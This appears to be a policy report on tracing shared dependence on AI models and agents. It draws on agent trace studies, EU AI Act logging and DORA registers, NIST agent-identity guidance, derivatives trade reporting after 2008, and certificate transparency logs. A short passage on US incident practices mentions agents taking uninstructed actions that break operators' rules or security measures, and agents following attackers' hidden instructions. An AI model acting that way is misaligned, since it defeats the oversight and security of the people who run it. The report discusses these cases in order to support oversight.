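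The arrows in Zheng and colleagues' graphs mostly show which request led to which, so an analyst would have to redraw them to show dependence on suppliers. Request counts can also be misleading. In the study, Kimi K2.7 Code and GLM 5.1 each received about 9% of requests, but one typically occupied more than 13 times as much computing hardware as the other, so moving one model's work elsewhere could be far harder than moving the other's.

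Most tool calls on this platform probably stayed inside it. Commands made up 52.2% of calls and searching or reading 29.1%, while web tools and the Model Context Protocol together made up 4.2%. But a command can also contact an outside service, so the share of calls that left the platform could be higher than 4.2%. An analyst would have to inspect the commands to find out.

*AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed public record, covering 635,886 sessions of programming agents on GitHub and 28.5 million tool calls. Claude models ran 56.4% of the sessions and GPT models 17.5%. Another 25.3% had no recorded model, so Claude's true share could be anywhere from 56% to 82%. Nearly all the sessions used GitHub's own Copilot agent, which ran on models from both suppliers. GitHub could therefore presumably move much of the work if one supplier failed. A simple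 count of calls would not reveal this kind of fallback.

Developers can also record their own use. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) published about 4,300 sessions and 430,000 tool calls from their daily work with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. These records cover tools from two competing suppliers, which neither supplier's own logs can do, but they describe only one group of researchers.

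Even one company's products can produce records that are hard to join. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026) used traces from four Microsoft 365 products, with 121 million model calls in all. One product left empty a field that others used to count conversation turns. Another logged tool use and other events but no model calls, so an analyst could see which tools it used but would have to identify its models some other way.

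Stored answers could also distort the call counts. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examined 24 hours of traces from three working agents and found that different sessions often sent the same requests to tools. An operator could save money by storing and reusing the answers. The tool would then receive fewer calls, and the agents could keep working through a short outage, but they would still depend on the tool for anything new.

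Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used public documents instead of logs in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. They searched the web for news about 36 major model providers and had a language model extract business relationships from more than 13,000 documents. The resulting map links about 9,700 organisations through supply deals, investments, partnerships and other ties. It is the widest of the maps in this section and the only one that follows chains across many companies. But it leaves out private deals and doesn't show whether a supply deal involves ten tasks a day or ten million.

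An analyst could use Cen and colleagues' map to find likely paths, then use logs, where they exist, to estimate how heavily each path is used. None of these studies measures total exposure across companies, because none includes records of what outside tools themselves call. A regulator could begin to fill this gap without collecting every trace, by asking the providers of the most popular tools which models they use and for what share of requests.

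## Which records does the law require, and who receives them?

A tool provider may refuse to tell a regulator which models it uses unless the law requires it to answer. In the European Union, the AI Act will require companies to log what certain AI systems do, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) already requires financial firms to report their technology suppliers. In the United States, the official work on identifying agents consists of voluntary guidance.

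### Which agents the AI Act covers

The AI Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk systems, and whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on what people use it for. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the uses that can qualify. AI inside products already covered by safety law, such as medical devices, can qualify too. Buying plane tickets is not a high-risk use, so the Act would not require any of the three companies in the flight booking to keep a log.

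Suppose a software company, HireCo, runs an agent that ranks job applicants and sells employers access to it. The Act calls HireCo the "provider" and the employer the "deployer", whereas Chan and colleagues would call HireCo the deployer because it runs the agent.

### What the log must contain

HireCo's agent must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*, the official online text of the rule. The log has to cover events that are relevant for three purposes:

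- identifying situations in which the system may become a risk or change substantially
- HireCo's own monitoring of the system after it goes on sale
- the employer's monitoring of the system in use

Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who checked the result. Even that list does not include the model or any outside service.

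HireCo therefore has to work out which events matter. Suppose its agent uses an outside service to check applicants' professional licences, and marks applicants as unqualified if it cannot find their licences. An outage at that service could lead the agent to reject good candidates, so HireCo would have a strong reason to log each call and any error. But the licence service is probably not a high-risk system itself, so Article 12 would not require its operator to record which model it used to answer. Like an ordinary trace, HireCo's log would cover only the company's own systems.

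The Act partly remedies this by requiring HireCo and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access HireCo needs to comply. HireCo could use such an agreement to find out which model the licence service relies on, but the supplier does not have to tell a regulator. The rule also exempts most free open-source tools.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that when people and AI systems work together, even a full technical log of inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors falls short of Article 12, because many serious failures come from poor human oversight or confusion over who was responsible for what. No court has tested this reading, and Article 12 is worded loosely enough to support a narrower one. For a study of shared dependence, the tool calls and model versions would be the most useful part of the log.

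The technical documentation that the Act requires HireCo to write before selling the agent may be a better source on dependence. Where relevant, it must describe any pre-trained systems or tools from other companies that HireCo used to develop the agent. HireCo must keep this documentation for ten years. If a regulator collected the documentation from every company that sells hiring software, it could list the models they have in common without reading applicants' files. The list would not show how often employers use each product.

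### Who keeps the logs, and who can see them

Articles 19 and 26 require HireCo and the employer to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Whichever of them runs the agent on its own servers will probably hold most of the logs. The period must also suit the system's purpose, so six months may be too short for some uses. For example, a bias in hiring might show up only in a full year's figures, and a company that kept logs for the minimum period would by then have deleted those from the first six months.

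Companies do not routinely send these logs to anyone. A national authority can obtain them from HireCo through a reasoned request, and must treat them as confidential. The employer must also cooperate with the authorities. HireCo must report serious incidents, and a report could lead an authority to ask for the related logs.

A rejected applicant has no right under the Act to see the log. If the decision had legal or similarly significant effects, the applicant can ask the employer to explain the agent's role in it and the main reasons for it. Data protection law may also give the applicant access to personal data in the log.

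Stein and colleagues worry that many employers might screen applicants with the same few systems. That would be hard to investigate this way. An authority could request logs from one company after another and compare them, but the Act does not set up regular collection or a shared format. The Act also creates a public database of high-risk systems, in which companies must describe a system's purpose and how it works, but they do not have to name the underlying model.

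### When the duties begin

The logging rules are already law, but companies do not have to follow them yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. The dates below are from the National Law Review and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
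| Stand-alone systems, such as HireCo's agent | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already fall under safety law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. This exemption may not last long for agents, since developers often replace the model or add tools.

The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, partly because the supporting technical standards were late. Two of these standards, both still drafts at the time, concern logging. ISO/IEC 24970 covers only logging by AI systems, while the European prEN 18229-1 also covers transparency and human oversight. Once the EU formally recognises a finished standard, authorities presume that a system built to it meets the parts of the Act that the standard covers. A standard with fixed fields for the model version and outside calls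 would make different companies' logs much easier to combine than Article 12 alone would.

### DORA's registers of technology suppliers

DORA has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU since 17 January 2025. Each firm must keep a register of its contracts for technology services and mark those that support a critical or important function, meaning one whose failure would seriously harm the firm or its services. National supervisors collect the registers and pass them to the three European Supervisory Authorities, which oversee banking, insurance and securities markets. These authorities combine the registers to find suppliers that much of the financial sector depends on.

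To decide whether a supplier is critical, the authorities consider four things:

- how badly a large failure at the supplier would affect financial services
- how important the firms that use it are
- how far firms' critical or important functions rely on it, including through subcontractors
- how hard it would be to replace

This is similar to total exposure because it includes reliance through subcontractors. The register also records how easily a firm could replace a supplier and whether the firm has identified an alternative. Ordinary traces lack this information.

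On 18 November 2025 the authorities named the first 19 critical providers. They include the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as Bloomberg, IBM, SAP and Deutsche Telekom. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the list. Each provider is now overseen by one of the three authorities, which can demand information from it, inspect it and recommend changes.

The first registers were probably not very accurate. In a 2024 trial, the authorities checked almost 1,000 of them, and only 6.5% passed all 116 data quality tests. Half of the rest failed fewer than five tests, so many of the mistakes may have been easy to fix. Firms have also had more practice since then.

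### A model behind a bank's search tool

Suppose a bank, like companies 4 and 5 in the six-company example, has agents that run on model B but use another company's search tool, which calls model A. The table shows how much of this arrangement the bank's register would capture.

| Fact about the bank's agents | Would the register show it? |
|---|---|
| The bank uses the search company | Yes, if the bank has a contract with it and recognises it as a technology supplier |
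| The search company uses the company that serves model A | Only if the tool supports a critical or important function and losing model A would disrupt the tool |
| The model is model A | No, the register has no dedicated field for models |
| How many tasks use the tool | No |

The bank would probably have to list both companies if its agents used the tool to detect fraud, but the second company could be missing if they used it to prepare marketing material. The bank might also overlook a free tool that an engineer connected to the agent without talking to the purchasing department. An agent that chooses its tools as it works could use one that nobody had entered in the register.

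Cloud hosting can also obscure which banks depend on the same model. If the search company reached model A through Amazon's cloud, the register might list Amazon, which hundreds of banks already list because they rent storage or computing power from it. A supervisor could not tell from Amazon's name which of those banks depended on model A. The register could also show different suppliers for two banks that both use model A, if one gets it from Amazon and the other from Google.

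Still, supervisors could link the bank to the company behind the tool, which they could not do from the bank's own traces. They could then ask the bank for call counts. If the model's host is one of the 19 critical providers, the authority that oversees it could presumably ask which financial firms use the model. The search company's customers would remain hidden unless it disclosed them.

### NIST's guidance on agent identity

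The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, published a draft concept paper on 5 February 2026 titled *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could work for agents, with comments due by 2 April.

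The project is mainly for companies that want to manage agents they already know about. *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, notes that the project does not aim to manage access by outside agents from untrusted sources, although later stages might. The project could help the booking agency keep track of its own agents, but would be less useful to an airline that received an order from an unfamiliar agent.

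NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo from 27 August 2026, draws on the comments and talks with people in the industry. Reece warned that agents may use their users' credentials, and Fisher and Galluzzo report that this is already common. They want each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the user or system operating it.

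If agents shared credentials with people, records would count the agents' requests as human activity, which would distort a dependency graph. The same can happen when an agent runs on an employee's computer under the employee's account, which Fisher and Galluzzo describe as common. Companies can address much of this internally with existing standards such as OAuth. They have little control over consumers' agents, and efforts to give agents credentials tied to their users are still at an early stage.

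Logs can also create a security problem. Fisher and Galluzzo point out that companies often leave keys and access tokens unprotected in logs and configuration files. On 15 September, NIST (2026) published its final guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), the second post in the series, came out on 27 October and covers the principles for building such systems. NIST also plans an online resource hub and further publications. All of this is advice on how companies should identify their agents, and none of the planned outputs is a collection of companies' records.

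### Reports of agents that break the rules

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. These include keeping evidence, contacting affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. The practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents.

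The reports cover only events in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's rules or security measures. An outage at a shared model provider would not count. An agent that followed an attacker's hidden instructions would not count either, because the definition excludes actions directed by an "adversarial source". Reports could still reveal a common weakness if several companies saw the same model break its limits and all chose to report it.

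### Identities for the government's own agents

In August 2026, Doug Cossa, the chief information officer for the US intelligence community, called for a common identity system that would include AI agents. *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), a PYMNTS news report, compares the idea to a digital birth certificate. Cossa argued that agents that request, store and process data need an identity just as people and devices do, and that this identity should determine what they may do.

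Cossa said the government did not yet have such a system across its agencies. His office had paid for work on a shared identity service and planned to start testing tools in the autumn. These plans were for the government's own computer systems, so they placed no duty on private companies. But if the system works across agencies with different suppliers and security rules, it would be a useful trial of identifiers that more than one organisation accepts.

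Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, recommends that organisations give agents identities that can be traced to someone accountable, and that they monitor and log the agents' activity. The framework is voluntary, and the organisations keep the logs themselves.

### Where the records go

| Record | Who keeps it | Who receives it | Status in December 2026 | Does anyone combine it across firms? |
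|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act logs | The system's developer and the organisation using it, depending on who controls the logs | A national authority that makes a reasoned request | Binding law, but the duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Not routinely |
| DORA registers | Each financial firm | National supervisors, then the three European authorities | Binding since January 2025 | Yes |
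| Identity records under NIST's guidance | The company running the agents | Nobody outside the company by default | Voluntary | No |
| Evidence of incidents under the US practices | The organisation training, testing or deploying the agent | Affected parties, the government and possibly the public | Voluntary | Possible, but only for incidents that companies choose to report |
| Agent identities in US intelligence agencies | Government agencies | Government agencies | Tests planned for autumn 2026 | The system would work across agencies |
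| Logs under Singapore's framework | The organisation using the agent | Nobody outside the organisation by default | Voluntary | No |

The EU could make DORA's registers more useful for tracking AI agents by adding fields for the model, its version and the company that serves it. Firms already have to list many of the suppliers involved, so the extra work would probably be modest. The registers would still cover only the financial sector, so they would leave out travel companies, for example.

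## What did compulsory derivatives reporting reveal after 2008?

DORA's registers list a financial firm's contracts with its technology suppliers. EU regulators also receive reports of individual derivatives trades from thousands of companies, and since 2014 they have used these reports to work out who depends on whom. Derivatives reporting is probably the closest precedent for a regulator that wants to join companies' records of AI agents.

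A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a share price. In a common type of interest-rate swap, one company pays another a fixed rate and receives a rate that moves with the market. The companies calculate both payments on an agreed sum called the notional amount, which they usually don't exchange. A swap with a notional amount of $100 million therefore normally puts much less than $100 million at risk.

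### What regulators could not see in 2008

Before the financial crisis, companies negotiated most derivatives privately, or "over the counter", and regulators had no full record of them. The investment bank Lehman Brothers had more than 900,000 derivatives contracts when it failed in September 2008. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US inquiry, found that a month earlier, officials at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York were still trying to work out who was exposed to Lehman.

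The insurer AIG nearly failed the same week. It had sold credit default swaps, which work like insurance against a borrower's default, on securities backed by risky mortgages. AIG's senior managers did not understand the contracts' terms and risks. The US government eventually committed more than $180 billion to AIG because it feared that the company's collapse would cause losses throughout the financial system. The Commission concluded that the millions of hidden contracts between large institutions had added to the panic.

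Other companies had also traded credit default swaps on Lehman's debt. CBS News put their value at $400 billion and reported that nobody knew who held them. The Depository Trust and Clearing Corporation (DTCC), which processes trades for the financial industry, had many of these contracts in a database. It processed $72 billion of them on 21 October 2008, according to elEconomista's *DTCC Successfully Closes out Lehman Brothers Bankruptcy*. After DTCC offset what each company owed against what it was due, about $5.2 billion remained to be paid. Better records could have both calmed some fears and revealed real dangers.

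### The reporting rules

In September 2009, the leaders of the G20 group of large economies agreed that companies should report all over-the-counter derivatives to trade repositories, central databases for regulators. The United States put this into law in 2010 through Title VII of the Dodd-Frank Act. The act gave the Commodity Futures Trading Commission oversight of most swaps and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversight of others, including those on single shares.

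The EU passed its version, the European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR), in 2012, and companies began reporting under it in February 2014. They have to report a trade within one business day of agreeing, changing or ending it. The rules also cover derivatives traded on exchanges. In the early years, a report had about 85 fields, including the parties, the terms, the current value and any collateral (cash or other assets that one party hands over as security).

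If both parties to a trade are in the EU, both must report it, while in the United States usually only one does. Double reporting lets regulators check the two reports against each other, but only if they can tell that both describe the same trade.

### Why the reports needed three shared identifiers

Suppose Bank A and Bank B agree to a ten-year swap with a notional amount of $100 million, and each reports it to a different repository in its own way.

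| Field | Bank A's report | Bank B's report |
|---|---|---|
| Trade reference | A-771 | 2093/B |
| Other party | Bank B (London) | Alpha Banking Group |
| Product | USD swap, 10 years | Fixed-for-floating, dollar |
| Notional amount | $100 million | $100 million |

A regulator's software would find two references and count two trades worth $200 million. It could not safely delete reports that look alike, because two large banks may well agree two genuine $100 million swaps on the same day. Regulators adopted three identifiers to deal with problems like these:

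- The **Legal Entity Identifier (LEI)** is a 20-character code for an organisation. With it, software can tell that "Alpha Banking Group" is Bank A, and can add up everything Bank A has agreed with anyone.
- The **Unique Transaction Identifier (UTI)** is a code that both parties give for the same trade. It lets the regulator count this swap once.
- The **Unique Product Identifier (UPI)** is a code for the kind of contract. It lets the regulator add up similar swaps without having to interpret each bank's description.

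If both parties report every trade but 30% of the reports have a reference that matches no other report, the regulator's total will be 30% too high. If those reports were unmatched because the other party failed to report or did not have to, the total would be correct. An analyst looking only at the unmatched reports would struggle to tell which had happened.

The identifiers were slow to arrive. The *Thematic Review on OTC Derivatives Trade Reporting* (2015) by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, found that many regulators could not accurately combine reports even within their own country. It attributed this partly to inconsistent trade and product codes and uneven use of the LEI. The EU did not introduce the UPI until 2024, fifteen years after the G20 agreement.

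### What went wrong with the reports

Regulators had hoped for a central view but got many separate databases. By 2014, 25 repositories in 11 jurisdictions were operating or had announced plans to, according to an FSB statement that DerivSource reproduced. The EU alone had six in 2016. Each produced several reports a day, and the number, content and structure of these reports varied between repositories. DTCC's European repository sent regulators more than 40 files daily.

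Many reports also disagreed with each other. Repositories had properly matched only 40% of reported swaps in the EU, according to the first official figure, published in FX Markets' *Data reveals Emir swaps report matching rates at 40%*. The figure came out through a freedom of information request, and most people in the market had expected it to be lower.

Abad, Aldasoro and colleagues (2016), in *Shedding light on dark markets*, give a detailed account of what it took to clean the data. They started with 6,077,028 reports of interest-rate derivatives that DTCC listed as open on 2 November 2015. They removed about a third of them before they had a usable list:

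| Reason for removal | Reports removed |
|---|---|
| No current market value | 1,253,677 |
| Second report of a trade already counted | 352,469 |
| Two reports of one trade that contradicted each other | 157,956 |
| At least one party had no LEI | 194,216 |
| Implausible amount, or no indication of who was buying | 52,544 |

Many of the reports with no market value were for trades that had already ended. A simple sum of the trades listed as open would have included these ended trades, which made up about a fifth of the total notional amount.

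The FSB's 2015 review found that secrecy and privacy rules often prevented banks from filing complete reports, because the banks could not name their customers to a foreign repository. In many cases the customer's consent solved the problem. Few foreign regulators had direct access to repositories, and the FSB found no working example of a regulator getting the data through another country's authority.

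Even after nearly ten years of reporting, poor data remained the biggest obstacle for staff at the European Central Bank and the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for risks to the whole financial system. In *A small step for EMIR, a giant leap for transparency*, Agostoni, Calabrese and colleagues describe companies that repeatedly reported implausible amounts, sometimes without ever correcting them. Analysts could not always tell whether a sudden change reflected a real danger or a mistake in a single report. The paper attributes these problems mainly to companies making too little effort to check their data before sending it.

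The penalties gave companies little reason to improve their reporting. In 2024, authorities across the EU imposed only €90,000 in fines for breaking the reporting rule, down from €342,705 in 2023, according to the *2025 Report on quality and use of data* (2026) by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which supervises the repositories.

### What later reforms improved

Early fixes included automatic checks on incoming reports, weekly comparisons of the two sides of each trade, and a common format for the data that repositories send to regulators. In April 2024, a larger reform called EMIR REFIT required companies to use a common format too. Repositories at first rejected about 20% of submissions for missing or incorrect data, but the rejection rate fell to between 1% and 2.5% over the following year, according to A-Team Insight.

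ESMA's figures show how the accepted reports improved:

| Problem | Share of records in mid-2024 | Share at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No matching report from the other party | About 30% | 10–12% |
| Outdated valuation | 25% | Below 5% |
| Blank or abnormal end date | About 11% | About 2% |

Some of this was probably recovery from the disruption the reform caused, since the first figures date from just after it took effect. Missing valuations rose to a peak of more than 25% in the second quarter of 2025, then fell to about 10% by the end of the year. Direct contact with companies also seems to have helped. ESMA asked national authorities to raise 228 problems with 86 companies, and within a year the number of misreported derivatives had at least halved in 65% of cases.

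Countries also removed many of the legal barriers to full reporting. By September 2018, all but three of the FSB's 25 member jurisdictions had dealt with them, according to the FSB's *Trade reporting legal barriers* (2018). The exceptions were Mexico, Saudi Arabia and China, where the position was unclear. Five jurisdictions still let companies hide the other party's name in some reports, but this typically affected 5% of trades or fewer.

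### A map of who trades with whom

After cleaning the reports, Abad and colleagues mapped part of the market. They chose one common product, a swap between a fixed rate and the six-month Euribor rate, so that the trades would be comparable. After they removed trades within the same corporate group, 319,804 remained. They used the LEIs to look up each company's sector and owner in commercial databases, then measured how much each sector had traded with every other.

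Trades between banks, including 16 large dealers, made up just under three-quarters of the notional amount that did not go through a clearing house. Fewer than 10% of the 5,969 companies in the map had such trades with more than five others, while a few had hundreds of partners. The dealers had very large portfolios, but most of their positions offset one another, so their net exposure to interest rates was small. A map based only on gross totals would have exaggerated their interest-rate risk.

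Abad and colleagues also could not include about a third of the swaps in their table of who traded with whom. These swaps went through a clearing house, which becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer, and the reports did not keep the names of the original partners. Records could lose the original parties in the same way when agents reach models through a router.

Later EU-wide figures supported the general picture. According to Markets Media, ESMA found that a few large companies were connected to many others in every derivatives market in 2018. Regulators also began to use the data during crises. ESMA says that national authorities checked it almost daily during the energy crisis of 2022–2023, and used it in 2023 to look for companies that might be hurt by troubles at US regional banks.

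### Two tests: Archegos and the UK pension funds

Archegos Capital Management, a private investment firm in New York, collapsed in March 2021. It had used total return swaps to bet on a handful of companies without owning their shares. In these contracts, a bank pays the client any gains on a share, and the client pays the bank a fee and any losses. Archegos made similar bets through several banks. The banks could not see one another's contracts, and Archegos misled them about its positions. When the share prices fell, it could not provide the collateral the banks demanded. The banks lost more than $10 billion, about half of it at Credit Suisse.

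Trade repositories should be good at revealing this kind of build-up, because the same client appears in every bank's reports. But the SEC's reporting rules for swaps on single shares did not take effect until November 2021, more than eleven years after the Dodd-Frank Act. Banks already had to report such trades if they made them through companies in the EU or the UK, and ESMA later used EU reports to study how Archegos had built up its positions. European regulators therefore had some of the evidence beforehand, but there is no public sign that any of them put it together in time.

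The UK pension fund crisis began in September 2022, when the government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them, and government bond prices fell sharply. Many pension schemes had invested in liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which use borrowing and swaps to keep their value in line with what the schemes owe pensioners. As interest rates rose, the funds had to find collateral within days. They sold government bonds to raise cash, which pushed prices down further, until the Bank of England bought £19.3 billion of bonds.

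The funds' swaps were reportable, and so was much of their borrowing, under separate rules. The basic danger was also known. Abad and colleagues had found in 2016 that the swaps of insurers and pension funds lost value when interest rates rose, although their data covered euro swaps, not sterling ones. In 2018 the Bank of England examined whether such investors could meet sudden demands for collateral. But a trade report does not show how quickly a fund can get cash from the pension schemes that invest in it. Some LDI funds served many small schemes and could not collect it fast enough.

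ESMA staff have since combined reports on swaps, borrowing and investment funds to estimate how much cash EU-based sterling LDI funds would need after interest rate rises of various sizes. They published part of this work in 2025. A similar calculation before September 2022 might have given regulators a useful warning if they had tested a large enough rise and known how much cash the funds could raise in time.

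The two cases suggest different weaknesses. US regulators had waited too long to require the relevant reports in the Archegos case. Most of the pension funds' trades were on record, but the records left out what turned a loss into a crisis.

### How agent calls compare with trades

The table matches the main parts of derivatives reporting with their closest equivalents for agents.

| Derivatives | Agents | Main difference |
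|---|---|---|
| Trade | A call to a model, tool or other agent | A swap can last for decades, but most calls are over in seconds or minutes |
| Counterparty | The company that runs the agent, or the company that answers the call | The company that answers may depend on others that the caller does not know about |
| Notional amount | The number of tasks that use the model or tool | The parties to a swap agree on an amount, but nobody agrees on the value of a call |
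| UTI | Trace identifier | Companies can remove or replace the trace identifier |
| UPI | A shared code for each model version or tool | Agent records have no equivalent code |
| Trade repository | A central database of agent records | No regulator requires one |

Reporting every call would produce a huge amount of data that would soon be of little use. EU repositories received an average of 53 million new or updated records a day in 2025. The agent platform that Zheng and colleagues studied made 11.7 million model requests in two weeks, so about 63 platforms of that size would produce as many records as the whole EU derivatives market. A report that arrived the next day would also be too late to prevent a problem with the call it described.

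The "trade state" reports used for derivatives are a better model. They list all the contracts open at the end of each day, and the list had 35 million records in 2025. Each company could similarly report each month which models and tools its agents relied on, how many tasks used each one, and what the agents would switch to if it failed. The booking agency would send the regulator perhaps a few dozen lines instead of records of 600,000 bookings.

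Suppliers could file matching reports about their customers. If the agency left out the fare-search company, that company's report would show the omission. But both would need to agree in advance on what to count. The agency might report 570,000 bookings that used the service while the fare-search company reported 690,000 calls, and both figures could be right if some bookings needed more than one search.

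Even perfect reports from both sides would cover only one link in the chain. In the six-company example, the search tool's provider would also have to report that it relied on model A. Some providers would probably be in other countries, so regulators could face the same kinds of legal barriers the FSB found.

Agent tasks have no agreed value, which makes dependencies hard to compare. A derivative's notional amount is a poor measure of possible losses, but both parties put the same number in the contract. A count of tasks gives a failed search for holiday photographs the same weight as a failed payment. Regulators could ask for separate totals for payments, medical advice and other sensitive uses, but companies would then have to sort their tasks in the same way.

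Agents can also switch suppliers far more easily than a bank can leave a ten-year swap, which normally requires the other party's agreement or an offsetting trade, so a map of agents could become outdated overnight. A count of tasks doesn't show which companies could switch in time, much as the pension funds' trade reports didn't show how fast the funds could raise cash. Reports on agents would therefore be much more useful if they included fallbacks from the start.

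### Extending the LEI to agents

The LEI would be the easiest of the three identifiers to reuse, because it identifies companies and is not specific to finance. If the booking agency's trace included the LEI of HostCo, which served its model, an analyst would not have to rely on the provider field, which wrongly contained `openai`. Regulators could also add up the use of services that belong to the same company but have different names or web addresses.

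The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which oversees the LEI system, wants to link individual agents to the organisations responsible for them. It would use the verifiable LEI (vLEI), a digitally signed version of the LEI that software can check. Identity Week reports that the International Organization for Standardization has extended its LEI standard to cover the vLEI.

GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) proposes building Agent Mandate Credentials on top of the vLEI. An agent would present its credential to prove which organisation it acts for and what that organisation has authorised it to do. The paper's examples include paying suppliers and buying data for background checks on companies. If the booking agency's agent ordered a ticket with such a credential, the airline could check that the order was placed on behalf of a registered company.

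*Why AI Agents Need Verifiable Organizational Identity* (Kech, 2026) makes its case with the examples of an agent that books a flight or transfers money, which look like ordinary transactions from the outside. *When AI agents transact, who stands behind them?* (Kech, 2026) argues that existing law can already assign responsibility for what agents do, but that companies lack a way to prove, quickly enough for automated transactions, who authorised an agent. Kech runs GLEIF, which would gain from wider use of its identifiers.

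The LEI could give stronger evidence of an operator's identity than a Web Bot Auth signature. With Web Bot Auth, an operator can escape a bad reputation by switching to a new web address. Starting again under a new LEI would be harder because it usually requires a legally registered organisation.

Agents' short lives make the plan difficult. A swap may need one identifier for ten years, but an agent may start several sub-agents for a single task and shut them down minutes later. GLEIF expects organisations to issue and cancel credentials frequently, perhaps while a task is running, and warns that systems may be too slow if an outside issuer has to approve each step. An organisation could instead prove its identity to an outside issuer once and then issue credentials to its own agents. The airline would have to trust the agency to issue them carefully.

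*AGTP Binding to the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI and vLEI)* (Hood, 2026) proposes connecting the LEI to AGTP, a protocol for agents. Hood last updated the draft on 30 October 2026, and it has no formal standing at the IETF.

An LEI would be less useful for agents that people run for themselves, because most individuals don't have one. It also identifies a company, not its products. If a supplier offered twenty models and one had a dangerous flaw, a regulator could use the supplier's LEI to find all its customers, but not to tell which of them had agents using that model.

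## What have public logs of web certificates achieved, and could agents be logged the same way?

Certificate Transparency (CT) puts the certificates that identify websites in append-only logs that anyone can read and check. Individual derivatives reports in the EU, by contrast, go to regulators and not to the public. Several proposals for registering AI agents copy CT's design.

### The false certificates of 2011

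When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a file that links the bank's domain name to a public key. A certificate authority, an organisation that browsers trust to check who controls a domain, signs the file. Browsers accept many authorities, and any of them can technically issue a certificate for any domain. Before Certificate Transparency (CT), an authority could issue a false certificate for a site it had never dealt with, and the site's owner had no reliable way to find out.

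In 2011, attackers broke into the servers of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. They issued at least 531 fraudulent certificates for domains including those of Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, according to MIT Technology Review's *Fake Certificates Reveal Flaws in the Internet's Security*. Somebody who controls part of the network can use a false Google certificate to pose as Gmail and read what users send. Bits of Freedom's *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011) describes credible evidence that the attack exposed the Gmail communication of hundreds of thousands of Iranians.

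After the break-in in June, DigiNotar revoked some of the certificates but told nobody. It admitted the breach only after someone in Iran saw a warning while logging in to Gmail and wrote about it on a forum. The Dutch government learned of the breach on 29 August. Chrome showed the warning because Google had built a list of its own keys into the browser, a protection most websites didn't have.

### How a certificate gets into a log

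Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, set out the current specification. Browsers still follow the original from 2013, according to MDN's *Certificate Transparency*, a page for web developers. The main steps are similar in both:

1. The authority checks that the applicant controls the domain. It then prepares a precertificate, which has the contents of the planned certificate but which a website cannot use.
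2. It sends the precertificate to several logs, along with the certificates that connect it to an authority the logs accept. Anybody can submit entries, and this condition stops people from filling the logs with junk.
3. Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp, which is a promise to add the entry within a fixed time, usually 24 hours for older logs.
4. The authority puts the timestamps in the final certificate and gives it to the website.
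5. Each log adds the entry to its records and signs a short summary of everything it contains.
6. When somebody visits the site, the browser checks the timestamps. If there are too few, it rejects the certificate.
7. Monitoring services copy the logs and tell domain owners about new certificates in their names.

Laurie and colleagues stress that the logs make a false certificate hard to hide but do not prevent an authority from issuing one. If DigiNotar's attackers had logged their Google certificate, Google could have found it within about a day. If they had not, a browser that enforces Certificate Transparency would have rejected it. A site owner who never checks the logs is protected only against unlogged certificates.

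### Proofs from a tree of hashes

The log's signed summary is a hash, a short fingerprint of some data. Changing one character of the data gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different inputs produce the same one. A log combines its entries' hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree. With eight entries it looks like this:

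```
                 root
             /          \
          E                F
        /   \            /   \
      A       B        C       D
     / \     / \      / \     / \
    h1  h2  h3  h4   h5  h6  h7  h8
```

Here `h1` is the hash of the first entry, `A` is the hash of `h1` and `h2` together, `E` is the hash of `A` and `B` together, and so on.

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. For the third entry, the log supplies three hashes: `h4`, `A` and `F`. The checker computes `h3` from the certificate and combines it with `h4` to get `B`. Combining `A` and `B` gives `E`, and combining `E` and `F` gives the root. If this matches the root that the log signed, the entry is in the log. The checker doesn't need to see the other seven certificates.

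Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A billion is about 2^30, so a proof for a log with a billion entries takes about 30 hashes. At 32 bytes each, they fit in less than a kilobyte.

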